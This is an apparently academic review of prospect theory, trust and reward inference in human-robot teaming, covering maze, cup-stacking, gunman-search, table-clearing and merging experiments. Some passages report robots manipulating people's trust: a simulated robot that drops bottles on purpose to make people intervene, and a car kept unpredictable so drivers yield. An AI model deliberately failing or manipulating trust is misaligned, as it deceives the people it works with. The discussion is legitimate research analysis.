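Some people do take more risk than they would if they were maximizing expected reward. In an experiment reported in an appendix to the same paper, 17 people played two maze games with a two-minute limit on each. Players could see the rewards in two versions of each maze, but they knew only that they had a 95% chance of being in one version and a 5% chance of being in the other. Twelve of them passed up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen avoided a route that gave 1.6 points but carried a 5% chance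 of losing 10, and settled for about 0.9, although the riskier route was worth more on average. At least ten people therefore took a risk for an unlikely prize and also gave up points to avoid an unlikely loss. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and tested them on the other. The prospect theory model did better here too, and this is stronger evidence for it than the survey because the test used choices that the models had not been fitted to.

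People also took the less cautious option in a virtual grocery store study by Suresh, Taylor, Riek and Martínez, as described by UC San Diego. Participants chose a path through a crowd that included shoppers with COVID, and they earned a reward for finishing quickly. They focused on the certain reward and gave less weight to the possible infection. Neither this study nor the maze task put participants in real danger, since the shoppers were virtual and the maze put only points at stake.

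A model that accurately predicts what most drivers do may still not be enough to decide whether the car should turn. Suppose a crash is as bad as 10,000 needless waits. A car that minimises expected harm should then turn only if the chance of the driver accelerating is below about one in 10,000. Thirty survey answers are too few to show that the chance is that low. Even if all 30 people had said they would stop, the true share of drivers who accelerate could still be nearly 10%. The two models differ in how well they predict the majority's choice, but the danger comes from the small minority who accelerate, and the survey is too small to test either model's estimate of that minority.

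### Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the cup-stacking experiments, a person and a robot arm built a tower together from five cups on a table. The robot had information about where the cups were and how to stack them, but not about which ones its partner would take. The pair could build a stable tower, which never fell and earned 20 points, or an unstable one, which took less work but had only a 20% chance of standing and earning 105 points. The unstable tower was worth slightly more on average.

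Fifty people first answered questions about the task online. They learned the odds from videos in which all five stable towers stood and four of five unstable ones fell, and they strongly preferred the stable tower. The prospect theory model scored −8.7 on the same logarithmic measure. The noisily rational model scored −1.3 with almost no variation between repeated fits, as one would expect of a model stuck at its limit, an even split between the towers. The paper reports a highly significant difference, but the test has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches 30 sampled sets of model parameters rather than 50 people. The test therefore shows that the two models reliably give different results for this group, but it is little evidence of whether another group would choose the same way.

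The researchers then tested ten members of the Stanford community in the laboratory, six of whom had worked with the robot before. Each person practised ten times, five with each of the robot's two models. Each then built one tower with each model, in balanced order, and the researchers used these final trials to compare the models.

Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for a cup its partner wanted and had to plan a new movement. One participant complained that it "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". With the prospect theory robot, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated that robot as more efficient and leaned towards preferring it, though their ratings of how well it understood or predicted them did not differ significantly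 between the two robots.

This is direct evidence for premise 3, since a robot with a wrong prediction got in its partner's way and slowed the work down. But the experiment was small, with only ten people. The paper reports the difference in path length as significant at the 5% level with a t statistic of 2.24, while the usual two-sided test requires 2.26 for a sample that size. The shortfall means little in itself, but this is the result that Kwon and colleagues present as evidence of safety.

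Path length is a poor measure of safety. The arm travelled further when it had to change course, so path length reflects interference, but it doesn't measure how close the arm came to anyone's hand, how fast it was moving, or whether it touched anyone. A robot that backed away from a person's hand and went around it would take a longer path but be safer.

The experiment also cannot show that the robot needed prospect theory, because any robot that expected its partner to build the stable tower would have reached for the right cup. Ten practice trials would have been enough for a robot to learn what its partner usually built, but Kwon and colleagues did not test one that only counted its partner's past choices. Risk attitudes also may not explain what people built. In the laboratory, people learned the odds from their own practice trials, and someone who tried the unstable tower five times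 had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand. That person might choose the stable tower because they underestimated the unstable tower's odds, even if they had no aversion to risk.

### Learning a partner's attitude during the task

The cup-stacking robot used a fixed model, fitted in advance to a group. A robot that works with one person might do better to start unsure of that person's attitude to risk and learn it from what the person does.

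A machine could do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose a partner can choose between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. With the settings used earlier, a noisily rational partner takes the certain $100 40% of the time, and a partner who follows prospect theory takes it 79% of the time. If the machine starts with even odds between the two and sees its partner take the $100, it should raise the probability that the partner follows prospect theory to 66%. After three such choices that probability should be 89%, and after five it should be 97%. The machine would then choose actions to suit the kind of partner it probably has, while allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

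Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, developed an agent that uses cumulative prospect theory to reason about a partner whose attitude to risk it does not know. The agent adapts as the two work on a shared task that involves risky decisions. Compared with an agent that assumed its partner was rational, it complied more closely with its partner's risk preferences, and its teams performed better, coordinated more fluently and did better on a measure of predictability.

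The partners in these experiments were simulated, and each kept whatever attitude to risk the programmer gave it. The people in the earlier gambling studies were far less consistent. The simulations can therefore show only that the method works if people resemble the simulated partners, although Smith and Zhang write that their results suggest it will work with biased partners in the real world. In a separate experiment with human partners, they did find that teams performed worse when a robot misjudged its partner's attitude to risk. That experiment is summarised in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

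Compliance with a partner's risk preferences is also a questionable measure of improvement when the stakes are high, because an agent that joins a reckless partner in taking risks would score well. Whether this is good teamwork depends on who bears the risk and whether the partner would endorse the choice after thinking it over.

Learning a partner's attitude to risk also takes time. A warehouse robot might see a colleague make five revealing choices in a morning, but a self-driving car has to decide before it has seen what an oncoming driver does.

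People's choices in a joint task also depend on what they expect the machine to do, so someone who avoids a risky route may dislike risk or may doubt that the robot will do its part. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, address this ambiguity by modelling both how people treat risk and how far ahead they reason about each other. A level-0 person does not reason about the other person's strategy, a level-1 person responds to a partner assumed to be at level 0, and so on. The researchers simulated two people leaving a room through different doors without bumping into each other, and their algorithm estimated the reasoning levels, risk parameters and rewards from the simulated people's paths.

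Tian and colleagues had to assume that every reward is at least 1 in order to prove that their calculation settles on an answer over many steps. This makes every outcome a gain, even a collision, which can only be a smaller gain than the alternatives. Loss aversion, one of the main parts of prospect theory, therefore has no effect. Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem in their main studies by modelling one decision at a time. But a person crossing a busy workshop makes many decisions in a row, and some possible outcomes are serious losses.

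### Biases that may help

The studies so far treat a partner's bias as something for the machine to work around. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021) argue in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* that some biases make coordination easier. They use the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters separately choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 point whatever the other does. If both choose the stag, each gets 5, but a hunter who chooses it alone loses 1.

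Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Going for the stag earns 5p − (1 − p) points on average, which equals the hare's 1 point when p is one third. A hunter who maximises expected reward should therefore go for the stag if p is greater than one third.

Ferreira and colleagues first looked at the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses the stag with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between the two choices. For hunters who maximise expected reward, this probability is one third. It is higher under many settings of cumulative prospect theory, and the researchers interpret the increase as better coordination.

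That interpretation is doubtful. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and nothing else changes, the equation becomes 5p − 2.25(1 − p) = 1. The equilibrium probability rises to 45% because each hunter now needs to be 45% sure of the other before the stag is worth the risk. If each hunter thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will go for the stag, both will go for it if they maximise expected reward, but both will settle for hares if they are loss-averse. A higher equilibrium probability can therefore mean that hunters are harder to persuade to hunt the stag.

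Their second model is more convincing. Two hunters move along a canyon with 16 positions, with hares at one position and stags at another, and their moves sometimes fail. Either hunter can catch hares alone, but catching stags takes both. The hunters reason about each other in levels, as in the model of Tian and colleagues. With the same settings, hunters who maximised expected reward failed to coordinate on the stags, while those who followed cumulative prospect theory succeeded. Coordination improved even when only one hunter was biased in this way. Shallow reasoning was enough, with one hunter at level 1 and the other at level 2.

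The bias that helps here is a kind of optimism that makes every good outcome look likelier than it is. The weighting function in the canyon game gives a 20% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.46, a 50% chance about 0.70 and an 80% chance about 0.88. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects also overweighted small chances, but they gave an 80% chance a weight of only about 0.61. The simulated hunters value points one for one, which means the exponent of their value function is 1. Lowering it to 0.99 or 0.95 made coordination difficult, and the median exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's data was 0.88. The reference point also matters, because hunters went for the hares when they regarded anything below 2 points as a loss.

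The model gives a reason to think that optimism helps two agents reach a prize that neither can get alone. Ferreira and colleagues used no human data, so it does not show that the biases psychologists have measured in people have the same effect. They recommend behavioural experiments to test their framework.

This result is compatible with premise 3, which concerns machines that misjudge a bias. In the canyon model, each hunter can work out what the other will do at the level below, so neither is unaware of the other's bias. A machine that didn't know about its partner's optimism could fail to benefit from it. If a person goes for the stag while the machine, expecting caution, goes for a hare, the person loses 1 and the machine gets 1, a total of 0, when they could have had 10 between them. But a machine that had seen the person go for the stag in most earlier rounds could learn to join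 in without any theory of why the person does so.

Biases can also affect opponents, as in a pursuit. In *Prospect Theoretic Approach to Pursuit-Evasion Differential Games*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2026) analysed mathematically a pursuer and an evader who both judge uncertain outcomes with the biases that prospect theory describes. These biases help the pursuer in some cases and the evader in others, and they make possible some captures that could not happen between rational players. A designer who knows only that a person is biased therefore can't tell whether the bias will help or harm the people around the machine.

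### Robots that change how people take risks

The models above treat a person's attitude to risk as fixed, but working with a robot can change it. Psychologists often measure risk-taking with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which the University of Southampton (2020) describes in its account of an experiment with 180 students. Each press of a key inflates a balloon on a screen and adds a penny to a temporary bank. The player can cash in at any time, but if the balloon bursts first, the player loses the money for that balloon.

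The best strategy depends on how likely the balloon is to burst. If each press carried a 2% risk, for example, a player would earn the most on average by pressing until the bank held 49 pence. A cautious player who usually stops at 20 and a risk-taking player who usually stops at 80 would both earn more by stopping closer to 49.

In the preregistered study *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio (2026) adapted the task so that people played with or against NAO, a small humanoid robot. People took more risk in both cases than when they played alone. Those who competed against the robot burst fewer balloons and scored higher, and more of them found a nearly optimal strategy, depending on how the robot behaved. Collaboration did not bring a similar gain in scores. In an exploratory analysis, women were more averse to risk when collaborating.

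Wille and colleagues did not test a robot that predicted its partner's behavior, so their experiment can't show that misprediction harms coordination. Their results do matter for modeling people, because a designer who measured people's caution while they worked alone would overestimate how careful they are beside the robot. At the junction, this error could cause a crash, because the car would predict a stop from a driver who is about to accelerate. Drivers may not respond to an autonomous car as players respond to a small humanoid in a balloon game. But since people in the experiment played differently with the robot as a partner than as a rival, the measurements should come from people doing the actual task with the actual machine.

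## Whether misjudging a partner's attitude to risk costs trust

Premise 3 also holds that mispredicting people damages their trust in machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from behaviour, since a passenger may distrust an autonomous car but leave it in control because the alternative looks worse. Trust still influences how far people rely on a machine, especially one too complicated for them to understand fully.

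Lee and See give three grounds for trusting a machine. Performance is what the machine does, process is how it works and whether that suits the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. A passenger might judge an autonomous car's performance by how many turns it has completed safely, its process by whether it waits for sensible gaps, and its purpose by whether the manufacturer seems to put safety ahead of speed. A car that keeps misjudging oncoming drivers gives the passenger reason to doubt its performance and process, even if the manufacturer does put safety first.

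Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is at a given task. If a robot arm always manages plastic bottles but usually drops wine glasses, someone with calibrated trust lets it handle the bottles but picks up the glasses themselves. According to Lee and See, people can compromise safety by relying on a machine inappropriately or by rejecting a capable one. A loss of trust in a robot therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone is in more danger.

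### A robot with the wrong model of its partner

Smith and Zhang's *What If I'm Wrong?* (2025) is the most direct test of premise 3's claim about trust. They summarise it in the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues. Each of 38 people played seven games in which a person and a robot pursue a target together and can take risks along the way. The four conditions varied whether the person was meant to be risk-averse or risk-seeking, and whether the robot's model of that attitude was right or wrong. The researchers also ran them with simulated people.

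Smith and Zhang trained one robot policy for risk-averse partners and another for risk-seeking ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program estimates the value of a move by averaging over its possible results, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the position that follows. Smith and Zhang replaced this average with the value that cumulative prospect theory gives the same results. They trained each policy on a range of prospect theory settings so that, without any data from real people, it could work with partners who were risk-averse, or risk-seeking, in different ways.

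The researchers could not look up participants' attitudes to risk or set them directly, as a programmer can for a simulated person, so they tried to create the attitudes they needed. They told some participants there was a high chance of a large penalty, to make them cautious, and told others there was a low chance of a small one.

When the robot had the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, with both simulated and real people. Games took longer, and the robot predicted its partner's actions less accurately. Teams with a risk-averse person took more risks than with the right model, and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer, so the robot was moving each team away from the level of risk its human member preferred. In a survey, people rated the robot with the wrong model as less trustworthy on average, and their trust in it declined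 over time.

Of these results, only the survey measures trust directly. Smith and Zhang connect the others to trust through Lee and See's grounds for it. They treat lost reward as evidence about performance, and long games and unwanted risks as evidence about process. This is plausible, but it assumes that people notice these problems and blame the robot for them. The summary also gives no effect sizes, so a statistically significant fall in trust could be large or small.

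The way the researchers induced the attitudes limits what we can learn about bias from the experiment. Suppose a shortcut is worth three points. Someone who has heard that it carries a 60% chance of losing 10 points should avoid it, because the average loss is six points, while someone who has heard that it carries a 10% chance of losing two points should take it. Both would be maximising expected reward given their beliefs, and a robot that assumes people are noisily rational could predict both choices if it knew what each person had heard. The participants may have resembled someone who takes a certain $100 after mishearing the odds of the gamble more than someone with a bias.

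Smith and Zhang also excluded eight people for not following the instructions about risk. This makes sense for comparing a right model with a wrong one, since the label "risk-averse" would be false for a participant who took every risk. But a deployed robot cannot exclude people who don't fit its categories. The exclusions also show that a designer can easily be wrong about someone's attitude to risk, even after trying to set it.

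The experiment also had no robot that ignored bias, the kind of machine criticised in premise 2, and this limit matters more for the argument as a whole. It compared only a robot that had the right bias model with one that had the opposite model. In Smith and Zhang's earlier simulations, a risk-aware agent did better than one that assumed a rational partner. Kwon and colleagues made the same comparison with real people in a cup-stacking experiment, which Smith and Zhang cite as evidence that a robot aware of risk attitudes earns more trust. But only ten people took part, and their ratings of how well the two robots understood or predicted them did not differ significantly.

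A model that assumes no particular attitude to risk may well do less damage than one that confidently assumes the wrong attitude. Suppose the team scores one point fewer per game with a neutral model than with the right bias model, and three points fewer with the opposite bias model. A designer who assumes that the partner is cautious, or that the partner is bold, must then be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the neutral model. That is hard when people's choices in one gambling task predict their choices in another so poorly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that misjudging a partner's attitude to risk reduces trust, but it is also a reason to avoid bias models that leave no room for doubt. Smith and Zhang draw a similar conclusion and plan to make the robot allow for uncertainty about its partner.

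They also suggest that a robot could repair lost trust by explaining what went wrong. This may be difficult when the mistake concerns risk. In an experiment reported in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led people into a hazard and then explained itself. Some partners said they had failed to detect the threat, which restored trust in their ability, benevolence and integrity. Others said they had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk, which restored trust only in their ability. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference. A robot that misjudges a cautious person has made an error, but its honest explanation would be that it took a risk it thought the person would accept, which sounds much more like the second explanation than the first.

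### Learning how much safety a person wants

A team led from the University of Michigan has studied a related problem, in which people differ in how much time they will give up for safety. Each participant plays a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. A drone reports how likely it is that a gunman is inside, and a software agent recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The participant makes the final decision. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds. If the soldier goes in without it and there is a gunman, the soldier loses five points of health.

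This trade-off between health and time is a preference, and the researchers do not treat it as a bias. In their simulations, meeting a gunman unprotected costs 10 units of health and sending the armoured robot costs 10 units of time. If a person puts weight w on health and 1 − w on time, and the chance of a gunman is p, protection is worth the wait when

w × p > 1 − w

Someone who gives health a weight of 0.9 should send the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 11%. With a weight of 0.7 the threshold is 43%, and with equal weights the protection never justifies the delay.

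The agent infers the weight from what the person does, using Bayes' rule. It also has to allow for trust, because someone may follow advice without agreeing with it. In the researchers' model, the probability that the person takes a recommended action is

t + (1 − t) × q

where t is the person's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that the person would have chosen that action anyway, according to the noisily rational model. If trust is 0.6 and the person would have chosen the action 30% of the time, the model predicts that they will follow the advice 72% of the time.

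*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) compared three versions of the agent. The first assumed that the person shared its own fixed weights. The second learned the person's weights and used them to predict behaviour, but chose its recommendations using its own weights. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them. Every participant completed a mission with each version.

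In the first experiment, with 30 students, the agent started from weights estimated from earlier participants, who had mostly cared more about health than time. Adapting to the individual made almost no difference to average trust, which was 0.73 with the fixed agent, 0.71 with the one that learned without adapting and 0.72 with the one that adapted. Participants reported less intention to rely on the adaptive agent than on the fixed one (3.7 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), possibly because its small adjustments made it less predictable.

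In the second experiment, with 24 other students, the agent started with no information about what people wanted. This time, average trust was 0.65 with the adaptive agent, 0.45 with the one that learned without adapting, and 0.42 with the fixed one. People followed the adaptive agent's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and found it less frustrating. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same pattern in 12 engineering students before data collection had finished, so the two reports may share participants.

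The fixed agent in the second experiment was a weak baseline. It took its weights from the same uninformed starting point, which treats health and time as equally important on average, even though gunmen were waiting at 23 of the 40 sites. The adaptive agent gained trust largely by moving away from this bad default. In the first experiment, a fixed agent with a good default earned at least as much trust as the adaptive agent did in the second, though the experiments used different groups of students, so the comparison is only suggestive. For people as alike as these students, getting the group's average right may be most of what matters. A more varied public might benefit more from personal adjustment, as Bhat and Shi point out.

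Simulations in Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that a mismatch in attitudes to risk damages trust mainly when gunmen are common. In those conditions, trust fell sharply when a bold agent advised a cautious simulated person, or the reverse. When gunmen were rare, simulated people kept most of their trust even in a mismatched agent, since bold advice seldom led to injury.

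Trust could also be low when the agent matched the simulated person's caution. This happened when both were extremely cautious and gunmen were rare. The simulated people judged each recommendation by how it turned out, so sending the armoured robot into an empty building counted as a failure. Suppose a person's trust is the share of recommendations that turned out well, starting from one success and one failure. If the agent always recommends protection and 12 of 40 sites hold gunmen, trust ends at 13 out of 42, or 31%. If 28 sites hold gunmen, it ends at 69%. The advice would be equally sensible in both cases for someone who cares enough about health.

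The model assumed that people judge advice by its outcome, and real people may be more forgiving of a precaution that proves unnecessary. If they do judge by outcomes, a perfect model of their attitude to risk will not be enough to secure their trust. Judging by outcomes is a different bias from the ones in prospect theory, so the agent would also have to predict how people will judge its advice afterwards.

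### Planning around trust

A robot can also estimate and influence a person's trust while it works. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a planner in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, before the paper that brought prospect theory into this debate. Their robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could step in and take any object it reached for. Moving the glass earned three points and breaking it lost nine. Moving the can earned two points and dropping it lost four. Moving a bottle earned one point and dropping one lost none. An intervention always scored zero.

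The robot could not observe trust directly, so its planner kept a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7. It raised its estimate after successes and lowered it after failures, by amounts the researchers had learned from 222 people online. It then used the estimate to predict whether the person would step in. A planner that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth most. The trust-aware planner began with the bottles, which people were happy to leave to it, and left the glass until last.

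Chen and colleagues tested both planners on 201 people who watched videos online and on 20 who worked with a real robot, which never failed. Teams with the trust-aware planner scored higher in both settings. With that planner, people online stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. People working with the real robot never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass after people had seen it succeed. Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two planners.

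The researchers then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time, and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to test whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it dropped the bottles to make them worried enough to rescue the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy lost 1.36 points on average, while one designed to maximise trust lost 1.65. More trust made the team worse off because the robot was unreliable. A robot that can lower people's trust on purpose could also exploit that trust, a danger that needs separate treatment.

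A planner of this kind needs a correct model of what people do when they distrust it, since some might ignore its advice and others might do the opposite of what it advises. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports simulations in which making a robot better at detecting threats did not always help the team when trust started low and the robot had the wrong model of how trust affected behaviour. A wrong model of this kind can therefore do harm even if the robot models everyone's attitude to risk correctly.

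*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work by studying what happens when people learn to take advantage of a predictable machine. Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals while an autonomous car tried to merge in front of them. Each person met three versions of the autonomous car, 20 times each. The first behaved predictably and tended to yield. The second stayed unpredictable so that drivers would remain cautious and let it in. The third switched between the two styles, becoming unpredictable when its recent merges had gone badly or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

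| Version of the car | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) | Did drivers let it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 | Less and less over time |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | Usually |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | About as often as the unpredictable car |

Drivers trusted the predictable car most but gave way to it least. This complicates premise 3, that coordination and trust suffer together. Mun and colleagues had a fairly accurate model of the drivers and used it to make the car hard to predict, which improved merging but reduced trust. Trust depends on how a machine uses its predictions as well as on whether they are right.

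Most of these planners start from a noisily rational model of the human. Chen and colleagues, Bhat and Shi, and Mun and colleagues all add something that changes over time, such as trust, a learned preference or a belief about the robot, but none uses prospect theory. Their results show that a better human model can improve trust or teamwork even if it doesn't include a bias about risk.

### When lost trust is a hazard

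In the table-clearing game, a person's doubt about the robot can help or hurt the team, depending on how reliable the robot is. If b is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will move the glass safely, leaving the glass to the robot is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average. Stepping in is worth nothing, so the person should step in if b is below 75%. Someone who puts b at 60% would therefore step in, which gives up three points if the robot never fails but saves the team an average of 7.8 points if it drops the glass nine times in ten.

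Stepping in is always safe in the game, but on the road a passenger who grabs the wheel halfway through a merge could cause the crash they feared. If stepping in meant losing two points on average, the threshold for leaving the glass alone would drop from 75% to 58%. Needless intervention becomes a safety problem when the machine is reliable and taking over is risky, or when the person does the job worse than the machine.

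A machine that misjudges its partner's attitude to risk may be a less reliable teammate even if its sensors and motors work perfectly. In Smith and Zhang's experiment, the robot with the wrong model led to lower rewards and fewer completed tasks. People who trusted it less were responding to a real fault, so their lower trust was not necessarily an additional harm. It could even help if it made them watch the robot more closely.

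The danger is greater if distrust spreads to things that the machine does well. Someone who has been annoyed all morning by a robot reaching for the wrong cups might ignore its accurate fire warning that afternoon. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number, so in their model people become more protective of the glass after the robot drops a bottle. They acknowledge that measuring trust separately for each of a machine's functions might be more accurate. The extent to which distrust spreads between functions matters a great deal for premise 4, but an experiment that compares trust within one task cannot show how far it spreads.

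Lower trust also does not have to hurt results. In Bhat and Shi's second experiment, trust was about a third lower with the fixed agent than with the adaptive one, yet the teams' scores for health and time did not differ significantly. Participants could see the drone's estimate of the danger and decide for themselves. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Rejecting the machine's advice would also be riskier for an operator who has no other information.

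*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a sharper mismatch between trust and performance. Teams with 90% reliable robots were the most productive, although their trust averaged only 38 out of 100. Teams with 40% reliable robots had the highest trust, at 73, and the lowest success rate. But Kalluri set the first group's initial trust at 20 and the second's at 70, so much of the difference in trust was present from the start. The simulation illustrates miscalibrated trust but doesn't show how often it occurs in real teams.

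Calibrating trust sometimes means getting people to trust a robot less. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. A team could build trust when it is too low, lower it when a robot is poorly suited to the job, or give people more control so that less trust is needed. They would have a robot refer decisions about values to a person, such as whether to keep watching a target building or help evacuate a civilian. The robot would then not have to guess how much risk people will accept, which would avoid some of the harm from misjudging it.

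Their framework also calls for measuring trust during a mission, when people have no time for a questionnaire. Researchers are trying to do this from behaviour. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), the best classifier identified with 84% accuracy which of a robot's movements a person preferred, and the most informative signals varied from person to person. This preference is only a rough sign of trust. A robot that relied on such an estimate could mistakenly increase the trust of someone who already trusted it too much.

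## What machines wrongly infer about people's goals from biased choices

The machines described so far use a human model to predict people's actions from their goals. A machine can also use such a model in reverse to infer goals from actions, which is called reward inference. The main technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function, or scoring of outcomes, that explains the person's behaviour.

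A machine that only has to copy people doesn't need to infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that copying is often not enough, because the machine may have to outperform the people it learns from or act in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. For example, a car that has copied drivers at junctions has nothing to copy at its first roundabout, but it can work out what to do there if it knows how its passenger values time, money and safety. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that engineers already use inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar driving environments.

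A machine that infers the wrong reward from its owner's choices will act on it in every situation, just as it would act on a correct one. The error therefore reaches further than a car's misprediction of a driver, which leads to a bad turn at one junction.

### A driver who pays $30 to avoid a ticket

The driver in the earlier example stops at a yellow light, accepting a $30 late fee on a rental car to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 ticket.

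If a driver pays $30 to avoid a 5% chance of a $500 ticket, a machine that assumes rational choice infers that getting the ticket would be as bad for the driver as losing at least $600. It attributes the extra $100 or more to something other than the fine, such as shame or a higher insurance premium.

Prospect theory explains the choice without assuming the extra $100. With the 1992 median parameters, the 5% chance counts as about 11%, so a driver who values the ticket at exactly $500 will pay the $30. A machine that used this model to infer the driver's values from the choice would conclude only that the ticket is at least as bad as losing $363, which is consistent with the true value of $500.

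Some months later the driver faces a certain $500 ticket, and the machine, which now manages the driver's money, can get rid of it by paying a lawyer $550. According to the reward it inferred, this saves the driver at least $50, so it pays, leaving the driver $50 worse off. This second choice involved no uncertainty, so the extra weight on small chances should not have affected it. The machine is mistaken whether or not the driver was foolish to stop. Even if such caution is rational, as Buchak argues it can be, it applies to gambles, and a certain ticket still costs $500.

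This error gets worse with more observations, whereas random slips would average out. Suppose the machine uses the noisily rational model with the rationality coefficient θ at 0.1 per dollar. It starts with even odds that the ticket is as bad as losing $500 or as bad as losing $700. Under the model, a driver stops 38% of the time if the $500 hypothesis is true and 62% of the time if the $700 hypothesis is true. After seeing the real driver stop once, the machine gives the $700 hypothesis a probability of 62%. After ten stops in a row, the probability is over 99%.

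One question about a certain ticket would reveal the mistake. But asking has little expected benefit when the machine is 99% sure, unless its designers allowed for the possibility that a bias explains the driver's stops.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer if its designers allowed for every possible bias. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, including all the person's errors and biases. If R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation, then

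p(R) = π

The machine observes π and has to find both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. The cautious driver therefore has many possible explanations:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep money | Gives small chances of loss too much weight |
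| To avoid tickets, each as bad as losing $600 | Maximises expected reward |
| To lose money | Has the same bias about small chances, and also mistakes the worst option for the best |
| Nothing | Acts out of habit, whatever is at stake |

If the driver refuses to pay $550 to avoid a certain ticket, the second explanation fails as it stands. But a machine could keep it by adding a blind spot for certain tickets to the planner. The explanations in the last two rows fit everything the driver could ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so watching the driver for longer would not help.

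When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the driver who wants nothing is about as simple as an explanation can be, since the program contains little more than a description of the behaviour. The driver who wants to lose money is barely more complicated than the one who wants to keep it, because the program only has to reverse two signs. A realistic account of a person is probably longer than these, since it has to describe every bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and it seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer but don't prove it, and the proofs they do give assume a programming language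 that is "reasonable" in a sense they define only loosely.

They conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions", claims about what people want or what counts as a sensible choice that can't be learned from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and hardly anyone watching the driver would suspect a wish to lose money. Reward inference can therefore still work, but it depends partly on the designer's assumptions, and more data may not correct a mistake in them. In the case of the ticket, it would be enough to assume that people want to keep their money and that their choices without risk show what things are worth to them. A designer who assumes bias too readily creates a different danger, a machine that disobeys people because it treats their instructions as mistakes.

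Even with the right planner, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that removes this ambiguity. The analyst must already know one way of acting that has an expected reward of zero in every situation, and this knowledge must again come from outside the data.

### Learning the bias from data

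Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the driver who wants to lose money, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows what the person wants in some tasks and can study the bias there. Under the second of these assumptions, a machine could watch the cautious driver gamble for known sums, then use what it learned about the driver's bias to interpret the stop at the light.

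Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, then held it fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. The simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal and five were biased: two were inconsistent over time, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version that chose noisily. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

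| What the machine assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed the person was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed the person was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner from an arbitrary starting point | 2.6% |

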